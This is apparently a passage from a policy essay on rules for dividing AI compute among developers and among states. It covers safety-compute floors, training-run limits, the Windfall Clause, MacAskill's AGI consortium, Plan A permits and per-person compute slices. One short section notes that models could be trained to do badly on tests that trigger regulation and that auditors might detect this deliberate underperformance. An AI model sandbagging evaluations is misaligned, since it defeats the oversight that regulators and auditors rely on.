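Committing early loses up to 5.9 points, at the 11.5% limit, when safety work does advance capability. Better models then arrive sooner, so customers lose less service than the regulator expected, and the regulator could have allowed more safety research. In these versions, a unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio when it assumes that a 25% safety share would have the side effects of another 5% in capability research. The versions with these larger losses may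 therefore be realistic.

The comparison covers only other constant shares, so it leaves out the 6.7 points the regulator loses by not front-loading safety work. Committing early can also make little difference even when the risk is very high. In one version where the danger continues after the takeoff period, the chosen shares leave a 99% risk, and knowing more in advance would barely help.

### One developer's restraint

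*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), another preprint with the same assumed risk, models three rival developers rather than one. Each chooses how much compute to put into capability research. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but a developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

Each developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the takeoff period) by at least

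*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 50%, the month must reduce cumulative hazard by 0.0825. If a common rule moved all three together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because no developer would lose ground to another and the rule would reflect the danger to all three.

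Gan chose *κ* so that the developers would put 50% of their compute into capability research. How hard they race is therefore an assumption of the model, which cannot show that real developers race this hard. The model can be used to compare what happens when one developer limits its research with what happens when all three do. If none of them do, the risk in the model is 75%.

| Limit on capability research | Risk if one developer keeps to it | Risk if all three keep to it |
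|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

The 0.06% limit would be best for the three developers jointly and would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69. If only one of them adopted it, its rivals would cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall about a quarter as much as it would under the common rule. With a starting risk of 25%, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

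The AI Futures Project's two floors would leave each developer 5% for capability research. In both of Gan's models, a developer that puts *x*% into this research finishes after *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50 ÷ *x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At 5%, this gives about 33 months, or 28 if safety work has the side effects the group assumes. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped altogether. A delay of 10 to 15 months could therefore use up much of the American lead.

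A floor for safety research alone would be much less effective. If every developer in Gan's model must put 25% into safety, all three put the other 75% into capability research and leave customers nothing, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. The model exaggerates this result because its developers earn no money from customers, but it shows that most of the slowdown in capability research would come from the customer floor.

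### A limit on every training run

A uniform limit leaves developers free to divide their own compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits in a draft treaty meant to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. The limit for post-training, which refines a model after its main training, would be 10²³ operations.

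A training run of 10²⁴ operations costs about a million dollars and is far below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations. The institute chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. It also expected the treaty to take a year or two to come into force, and each year developers learn to get the same results with about a third as much compute. After two years, a run at the limit could match one that now takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms to keep the limit from weakening further.

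The institute would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly, but developers can measure these only after training, which may be too late. They can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and inspectors can verify the total by monitoring the chips. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though, because better data can make a model more capable without any extra compute.

The institute's reasons for limiting each run concern danger and verification, but the limit also avoids bargaining over company quotas, since one number applies to every developer, including newcomers. Developers would have no allowances to trade, whereas other proposals would let states trade compute permits. However, the limit does not cap total compute, so a developer with enough chips could apply to do a hundred runs just below it.

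### A threshold that moves compute

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose an if-then rule in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If developers passed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff to safer work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or studying how to make automated research safer and society more resilient.

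Developers may find such a rule easier to accept because it requires little of them now and may never apply. The veil of uncertainty might also help, since developers cannot be sure who will reach a threshold first. Fist and colleagues add that even after developers had moved their resources, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

The proposal needs numbers before officials can apply it. Fist and colleagues want careful analysis to determine the thresholds, and they recommend that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, write guidelines on managing the risks. To use hypothetical numbers, a complete rule might require a developer to move 20% of its research compute once AI systems ran half of its experiments without supervision. Developers near that threshold could stay below it by putting a person nominally in charge of each experiment.

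If the threshold depended on how well models did on tests, a developer could train its models to do badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and using AI to search the developer's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

### Relabelling capability work as safety work

If a rule favours safety research, developers have a reason to label other research as safety research. They may not have to lie to do this, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two.

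The group would therefore require developers to publish the results and code from work done with their safety compute. Suppose a developer uses compute worth 10 on an experiment that would give it a secret advantage worth 15. If publication lets rivals use the result and reduces the advantage to 4, the developer loses 6. Auditors then mainly have to check that the developer published everything, which is easier than deciding what the experiment was for.

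The incentive is weaker if the developer can use the result for some months before publishing it, and Gan notes that delayed releases give developers this head start. Strict publication rules could also make safety research less useful, because developers would not want to reveal how their newest systems work by experimenting on them. The AI Futures Project would exempt some code for this reason and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. But each exception requires the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

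The customer floor also has a loophole. An outside company could pay to generate training data with a developer's models and then sell that data to the developer. The group proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

Poor records make relabelling easier. Gan reports that Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic also plans its compute as a single pool instead of by workload. If the estimate is roughly right, a floor of 25% of all compute would require Anthropic to at least quadruple its compute for safety research. Without better records, it could meet part of that increase by relabelling other work as safety research.

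A training limit largely avoids the problem because inspectors count operations regardless of their purpose. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty allows exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, and developers could try to fit other work into them. An if-then rule is more vulnerable because officials would have to decide how much research a developer had automated and then whether the work it switched to was safer.

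### Entrants and incumbents

Equal percentages can affect developers differently. An established developer has customers, so it can meet a 70% floor for serving them. A start-up with 10,000 chips and no product would have to leave 7,000 idle, use 2,500 for safety research and build its first model with 500. The AI Futures Project would apply the floors only to frontier developers, which would spare most start-ups. But incumbents might then use shell companies to avoid the floors.

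Exempting real entrants may also make everyone less safe. In Gan's model, each developer puts 11% of its compute into capability research when there are two developers, 50% with three and 95% with four. These figures assume that every newcomer has as much compute as the others and adds no danger of its own. If newcomers do add danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

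A training limit that applies equally to everyone may still protect incumbents. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, people could keep using models made before it took effect, including those above the limit, so an incumbent could keep selling a model that no entrant was allowed to match. Entrants could download older public models and refine them within the post-training limit, but not an incumbent's private models.

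A trigger based on each developer's own research would restrain the leaders first and give others time to catch up. It could also penalise a careful leader while a reckless rival continued, whereas Fist and colleagues want policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. An industry-wide trigger would avoid this, but it could restrain a start-up because of its rivals' research.

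### Antitrust limits

Developers that agree on one of these rules among themselves may break antitrust law. US courts generally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies this test to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting. Gan would distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

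A minimum share is hard to classify in this way. A 70% floor for customers would increase the supply of existing models but delay better ones. Competitors can break the law by agreeing to hold back technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel exhausts. AI developers could argue that their agreement made people safer, but they would probably want legal assurances before signing it.

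The simplest solution is for governments to impose the rule, since developers that obey a law have not agreed with each other to restrict anything. The AI Futures Project mostly assumes that the US government would do this, though it thinks coordination between companies might be enough for some of its proposals. States that joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty could also put the treaty's limits into national law. A developer can restrict itself without any agreement, but in Gan's model a restriction adopted by one developer achieves at most 30% of what it achieves when all three developers adopt it.

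On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most prominent joint commitment that AI companies made that year. They agreed to adopt internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and it does not fix compute shares, set a minimum for safety compute or limit the pace of development.

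The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but these meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns, according to an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring that Gan cites. The accord leaves open whether governments should later turn its four steps into law. Even if they did, each company could divide its compute as it liked.

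## Proposed rules for dividing compute and benefits among states

Nobody can impose a rule on every state the way a government can impose one on the developers in its territory. A rule for dividing compute or benefits among states therefore has to leave the states that hold most of the compute better off than they would be without the rule, which limits how much it can help other states.

### Reasons for sharing

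Clare, Manning and Dennis, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2025, give several motives for sharing AI's benefits across borders. Sharing can support growth in poorer countries and help them build and control their own technology. It can also serve the sharer's foreign policy, for example by strengthening alliances or bringing more states into agreements on AI.

These motives lead to different formulas. A donor that cares about growth would give most to poor countries, and cheap access to models might be enough. A donor that cares about self-determination would give chips and training instead, because the donor could cut off access to its models at any time. A donor with foreign-policy aims would give most to states that could otherwise cause trouble. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) openly adopts this last motive,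 proposing benefits for outsiders, especially those that might steal a model or cut corners on safety to catch up. A poor state with no AI programme has the strongest claim to aid meant for growth, but it has little to offer a donor that wants restraint in return.

### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI developer promises to give away part of any extremely large profits. Developers would sign before anyone knew which of them would earn such profits. Signing then would cost little, because most signatories would probably never have to pay.

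The payment depends on the developer's yearly profits as a share of world output. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, the developer pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a developer makes $3 trillion in profit. It pays nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion and $400 billion on the last $2 trillion. The total is $409 billion, or about 14% of its profits.

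Because the brackets grow with the world economy, the same profit can produce a much smaller payment later. If world output tripled to $300 trillion, a developer that still earned $3 trillion would owe only $27 billion. The payment also shrinks when the same profit is divided among several developers. In a $100 trillion economy, three companies that each earned $1 trillion would owe $9 billion each, or $27 billion in total. The clause therefore raises a lot of money only if one company earns a very large share of the world's income. It also gives that company a reason to split itself up, unless the contract counts companies under common ownership as one.

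The proposal is much less definite about who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss aims and possible ways of distributing it, but they don't give a formula that Kenya or Brazil could use to work out what it would receive. A developer could sign the clause and leave the question of shares entirely to whoever runs the fund.

Others have since suggested who should receive the benefits. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI wealth, argues for a global dividend system in *The Missing Institution*. An opinion piece in Addis Fortune (2026) suggests an international fund to protect countries that have no leading AI company, paid for by a levy on the largest AI and cloud companies. The levy could be based on profits or computing use. Computing use is probably the better base, because a company can change its reported profits by assuming a different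 lifespan for its chips, while operations or chip-hours are harder to disguise.

Many proposals would share the money from AI only within one country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a plan by Alex Bores, a candidate for the US Congress, for an AI dividend that would insure workers against losing their jobs. OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies. Neither plan would pay workers in other countries, such as someone in Manila who lost a job to AI.

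The Windfall Clause would be harder to abandon than OpenAI's old profit cap because it would be a contract that another party could enforce in court. But the recipients could enforce it only if the contract gave them that right, and a company that earned 3% of the world's income might be difficult to sue.

### Votes and profits by investment

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the satellite consortium. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The Forethought note on the project includes a draft treaty, though MacAskill presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

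The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

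Equity determines profits and votes:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries and companies | 23% |

Founding members would invest in proportion to their equity. These starting shares are negotiated quotas, since no formula determines the 52% or how the eight other founders divide their 15%. MacAskill justifies the US share by arguing that the country already dominates AI and would not join for much less.

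Countries in good standing would divide the 10% reserve by a formula, with half shared equally and half by population. If there were 190 such countries with 8 billion people between them, a country of 1.4 billion would get about 0.90% of the project's equity and a country of 400,000 about 0.027%. The small country would get roughly 100 times as much per person, because almost all of its share would come from the half divided equally.

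A simple majority of votes would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or amending the treaty, would need two thirds. That sounds like a real limit on a member with 52%, but companies would hold equity without votes. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would have

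52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

of them, just over two thirds. If the reserved 10% carried no votes either, companies would only need to buy 12% of the equity for the United States to reach two thirds. The draft treaty points that way, because it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for other countries in good standing.

As a second safeguard, MacAskill's main proposal requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need five of the others. But the draft treaty omits this requirement and mentions only the two-thirds vote. The negotiators could solve the problem by restoring the requirement, or by counting two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes.

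Voting rules would not stop the United States from seizing the data centres, half of which would be on its territory. MacAskill would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that disable the machines. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

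The other founders would have some leverage before signing. MacAskill suggests that a group of democracies agree among themselves first and then approach the United States together. They could offer to share the costs, or threaten to withhold the lithography machines that chipmakers need. Such a threat would leave the United States worse off without a deal, which should win the others a better share. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments might act very differently if they believed AGI was close.

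The shares would be part of an interim arrangement, and the members would have to agree on a definitive one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The original Intelsat also started with interim terms, and its members later replaced their quotas with shares based on use. Members of an AGI project would renegotiate in a more unusual situation, because by then the United States might have had access to AGI for several years.

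### Shares that anyone can buy

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave the division to the stock market. One or more companies would develop AGI, and governments, funds and individuals around the world would buy their shares. Japan's stake, for example, would depend on how many shares Japanese investors bought, so nobody would have to agree on how much Japan deserves.

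A few fixed rules would restrict the market. Bostrom suggests that each foreign country might face a high ceiling on ownership, such as 20% of the shares. The company might also issue classes of shares with different voting rights, for example 1 vote for a class A share, 10 for a class B share and 1,000 for a class C share. Anyone could buy class A shares, while B and C shares might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, with C shares going to key founders.

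These classes can separate money from influence almost completely. Suppose a company has 900 A shares, 90 B shares and 10 C shares, all with equal claims on profits. The C shares earn 1% of the profits but carry 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or 85%. A country that reached the 20% ceiling by buying 200 A shares would have less than 2% of the votes. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, and he would like both profits and votes to be widely spread.

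The obvious objection is that people with more money get more of the company. Bostrom accepts this, but argues that the realistic alternatives are worse for most of the world. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. If the US government ran the project instead and every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would share everything and the rest would get nothing. The coefficient would then be

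1 − 0.042 = 0.958.

Global shareholding would therefore be slightly more equal than American nationalisation, if investors owned AGI companies in roughly the same pattern as they own other shares. This comparison measures inequality among all the world's people and is a poor guide to how the poorest would fare. They own almost no shares now and would get almost nothing directly under either arrangement. Bostrom suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for them, and taxes on profits would spread some of the gains further.

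Shareholders' claims would rest on ordinary property law, which Bostrom thinks may be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. He wants the host government to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises.

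The host would still regulate safety and could stop the company from developing more advanced models. Foreign shareholders could lose a great deal from such an order, even if their percentage ownership stayed the same. They would also find it hard to tell whether the order was a sincere safety measure or an attempt to keep AGI in American hands.

### Permits and dividends in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not predict it. According to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the plan's authors give it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance. The deal would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country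 would regulate its own companies, and the other countries would check that it was doing so.

The plan divides compute through a cap-and-trade scheme. An authority caps the total, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets holders sell them. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage from the scenario that limits the production of compute and robots to fourfold growth a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

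A cap-and-trade scheme needs a way to allocate the initial permits. Under Plan A, each government auctions permits within its country and uses the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend, as the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains. It is less clear how the countries would divide the total among themselves. The scenario gives a number for the United States, but neither the LessWrong review nor a detailed critique of the plan's decision procedures mentions a formula behind it. Without a formula, countries would set their caps by negotiation.

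If states can trade compute permits freely, the initial division may have less effect on who ends up with the compute than on who ends up with the money. Suppose there are 100 permits, and at a market price of $1 billion each, American companies want to use 70 and Chinese companies 30. If the United States starts with 70 and China with 30, nobody trades. If they start with 50 each, American companies buy 20 permits from China for $20 billion, and each country ends up with as much compute as under the 70-30 split. This only works if governments allow the sales. A government that regards compute as a source of military power may refuse to sell to a rival or to depend on buying from one, and then the initial division also determines who has the compute.

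The LessWrong reviewer expected the robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate and saw no natural compromise between China and the United States. China would probably object to equal permits per person, which would reduce its lead in robots, and the United States would object to permits in proportion to existing robots, which would preserve that lead. The two countries would also argue about what counts as a robot.

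Their interests are roughly reversed for compute. The United States hosts most of the world's high-performance AI compute, so it would gain from permits based on existing stocks. China has about four times as many people, so it would gain from permits based on population. A deal could base both robot and compute permits on existing stocks, which would preserve China's lead in robots and America's lead in compute. But the reviewer suggested leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, which would remove the chance to trade one concession for the other.

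*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) suggests working out alternatives to the plan in similar detail. One is an arms-control agreement that limits each country's stock of AI chips or the number it adds. A limit on chips would leave less unused computing power for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed, but states would have to settle their shares at the start rather than waiting until permits became scarce.

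Cap-and-trade can have different purposes. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) worry in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the race for scale has priced academics and smaller companies out of AI and increased its environmental harm. An auction like the one in Plan A would not help a university much, because the richest companies would outbid it. A scheme meant to help small users would have to give them some free permits to use or sell.

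### Who gets the dividend

Plan A's US government pays out most of its permit fees to American adults. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the dividend starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and rises to $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The $45,000 figure is at least consistent with the price of permits. If the number of robots quadruples in a year, 60 million of the 80 million are new. Permits for those at $200,000 each would raise $12 trillion, about enough to pay $45,000 to each of some 270 million adults.

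In 2032 the US government also pays an average of $1,200 each to about 4 billion adults in the rest of the world, for a total of $4.8 trillion. The payments exclude China because it has a similar boom of its own. People outside the United States make up about 94% of the recipients and get about 28% of the money. An American gets 37.5 times as much as a recipient abroad. By 2035 the foreign payment reaches $10,000 and the American one reaches $1 million, which raises the ratio to 100.

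Even $1,200 would be a large sum in many poor countries, but their citizens would have no claim to it and would receive American permit fees only as long as the American government chose to send them. They would be better protected if their own governments received some permits at the start, because those governments could sell the permits and would not depend on a yearly decision in Washington. The same number of permits would also bring in more money as the price rose.

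### Decisions by bargaining strength

The states in Plan A would also have to decide which kinds of AI research to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the plan has detailed rules for monitoring compute but almost none for settling disagreements about its use.

The critic discusses an episode in the scenario where a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. The research is public, so everyone soon knows about it. Chinese regulators think the technique is safe, but American regulators want to ban it because they can't fully test a model before release if it will keep changing afterward. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and China finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The scenario's general rule is that states ban practices that most of them, "weighted by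 bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

According to the critic, that is what would happen without an agreement. States sign agreements partly to limit what they can fight about, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they set up a procedure for trade disputes. The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight. With only two parties, nobody can break a tie. If other states could vote, either China or the United States would expect to lose some votes and would refuse to join.

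One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought it had chosen correctly. The author would gladly accept a better procedure if someone proposed one that worked, but said that even without one, doing research in the open and negotiating case by case would be considerably better than the present situation.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would deter states from joining. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's new data centres, but each would lose its own by doing so. A government would want to know how it could settle a dispute before it came to that. It might also worry about a rival that would lose less from the destruction. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, China would have the better outside option and could gain from the threat in every dispute without ever carrying it out.

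Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, defends a loose arrangement on other grounds. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he compares Plan A to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact and would work out problems as they arose. This is a reasonable way to handle unforeseeable discoveries, since a treaty signed in 2029 could hardly include a test for a type of learning invented in 2031.

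States have less reason to leave the permits to bargaining, because chips are countable and states can anticipate arguments about how to divide them. They could fix the national caps by formula and leave judgements about dangerous research to their officials. They could at least agree on what happens while they discuss those judgements. For example, they might suspend any disputed practice for 90 days, so that the state that wanted to go ahead could not gain by stalling. The other state could abuse the suspension to delay a rival's product, so they would probably also need to limit how often each state could use it.

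### Access in return for safety

Several proposals offer AI's benefits to states that accept safety rules. Robert Trager of Oxford and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify whole jurisdictions whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. Participating states would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. This would give states an economic reason to regulate their developers properly.

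MacAskill's project has a similar condition. Countries in good standing would get part of the equity, access to some of the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products. To qualify, a country must not have attacked a member or tried to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. The limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so most states could obey it without changing what they do. A country that lost its standing would lose its equity and all AI-related trade.

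The limit on operations is fairly objective, since inspectors can check it. "Other aggressive action" against a member is much vaguer. Members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country was in good standing, and the United States could hold close to that share of the votes alone. Members could punish a country over a political dispute while citing a general rule. The draft also promises a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but gives no formula for calculating it.

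A state with its own AI programme will accept the conditions only while access is worth more than the programme. A state without one gives up nothing by accepting them, so it will take almost any offer. The difficulty with sharing for foreign-policy reasons is that the sharers may then see little reason to be generous to such a state.

To enforce conditions, the sharer also has to be able to stop sharing. It can quickly cut off a cloud service or withhold next year's dividend, but it can't take back a model that the recipient has already downloaded. Chips are in between, because they stay with the recipient but lose most of their value within a few years. Conditions are therefore easiest to enforce on the benefits that leave recipients most dependent, while a country that wants its own AI industry would ask for the benefits that leave it least dependent.

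A sharer that earns money from access would want to forgive an offence quickly, because punishing the offender also hurts the sharer. Members of a compute pool that punishes overuse by shutting down the cluster would have the same incentive. MacAskill's equity reserve avoids this problem if the offender's portion goes to the countries still in good standing.

### A compute alliance on Gavi's model

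An alliance modelled on Gavi would pool donors' money and negotiate with cloud companies for a large block of computing hours for poor countries. It could copy Gavi's income threshold and rising co-payments.

The cost would be modest at first. Running 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $24 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for each chip. An alliance that provided this much compute to each of 50 countries would spend $1.2 billion a year. If each country paid 20% of its share, it would owe $4.8 million a year, and the donors together would owe $960 million. A bulk discount could reduce these costs, but the alliance would be unlikely to get one while buyers were competing for every available chip.

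Need is harder to define for compute than for vaccines. Gavi can estimate how many doses a country requires from the number of children born there, but no such figure exists for compute. A country with 1,000 trained researchers and no chips could use its compute hours immediately, while one with the same income and few researchers might leave most of its hours idle. An equal allowance would waste hours in the second country, but an allowance based on demand would mostly help countries that were already ahead. Countries also cannot save unused hours for later, as they can keep vaccines in cold storage for months. The alliance could handle this by letting countries trade hours, or by taking back those they had not booked a month in advance.

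In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund with a similar purpose. Governments and companies would contribute money or resources, and the fund would help countries that lacked compute, data or training. The advisory body wanted every country to have at least a basic level of access to AI, but it did not aim to give them all the most advanced systems.

Such an alliance could apply its threshold with little argument, as Gavi does, but donors would still choose the size of the pool, so a recipient would know that it qualified but not how many compute hours it would get in five years. The alliance could also give recipient governments seats on its board, as Gavi does, which would partly meet the objection about who writes the formula.

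### An equal slice for each person

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that everyone might receive a slice of the compute that runs a future AI model. People could use their slice, sell it or give it to a cause such as cancer research. He has also talked about a version in tokens. This is the simplest of the formulas because it only divides the total by the number of people. Everyone qualifies, and nobody has to measure income, investment or need. Altman did not give a detailed plan, and he left open who would supply the compute and who could change the amount.

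Suppose everyone in the world received a billion tokens a year. At Ornn's estimate of $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens for open models, each person's allowance would be worth $120 to $350. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1 trillion to $2.8 trillion a year. Tokens from the most advanced models would cost more.

A fixed number of tokens could lose value, as a fixed number of chips could. If the price fell by 90%, the same billion tokens would be worth $12 to $35. Promising a percentage of all compute would avoid this, but somebody would have to measure the total. A provider promising tokens would also have to say which model they were for, since a billion tokens from an old model might soon be worth almost nothing.

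Most people would probably sell much of their allowance, because few could use a billion tokens. Companies would buy the tokens, so roughly the same users would end up with the compute as in an ordinary market. For the sellers, the plan would amount to a cash payment whose size depends on the price of compute. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares the debate about redistribution to the choice between giving poor people money and giving them food stamps, and says the main disagreement is over how much control of the capital citizens should have. Equal compute gives them a little more control than cash does, since a village or a union could pool its members' allowances to run something it wanted, but less than owning the data centre would.

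A government might also claim its citizens' slices and use or sell them itself. The slices would still be divided among states by population, but people would depend on their government for any benefit. Giving people their slices directly avoids this but requires a reliable way to check that nobody registers twice, the same problem a cluster has with duplicate accounts.

Altman's more recent plan is closer to an ordinary public fund. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes an April 2026 proposal to give every American a stake in AI's growth through a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies. Switching from equal shares for everyone to equal shares for Americans would exclude nearly all of the original recipients.

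### Rich, populous and compute-poor states

The proposals by MacAskill and Bostrom divide shares mostly according to investment, Altman's divides slices according to population, and an alliance like Gavi would divide according to need. A hypothetical example shows how much the results differ.

Three states share a pool of 100 units of compute. R is rich, with 100 million people, and pays 80% of the cost. P is populous, with 800 million people, and pays 15%. S has 100 million people and pays 5%. The states again measure need by the shortfall from a target, here 0.25 units per million people. R owns 200 units outside the pool and needs 25, so it has no shortfall. P owns 120 and needs 200, so it is short by 80. S owns 5 and needs 25, so it is short by 20.

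| Rule | R (rich) | P (populous) | S (compute-poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Population | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Need | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 90% by investment, 5% equally, 5% by population | 74 | 19 | 7 |

The last row applies the idea behind MacAskill's reserve. R loses only 6 units, and S rises from 5 to 7, mainly because S gets as much as the others from the part they divide equally. A small state should therefore argue for equal shares per country, and a large one for shares per person.

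R would not accept a division purely by population or need, because it could keep its money and buy its own compute. Suppose the states get a better price by buying together, and each would get 17.5% less compute if it spent the same money alone. R's money would then buy 80 units within the agreement and 66 outside it, so the others can ask R to give up at most 14 units.

They can divide those 14 units in more than one way. If the formula weights population at 20% and investment at 80%, R gets 66, P gets 28 and S gets 6. If it weights need at 17.5% and investment at 82.5%, R still gets 66, but P gets about 26 and S nearly 8. Only P and S have a reason to care which formula they choose, so the two states with the most to gain from a fairer formula may bargain against each other, and R can offer its support to whichever of them asks for less.
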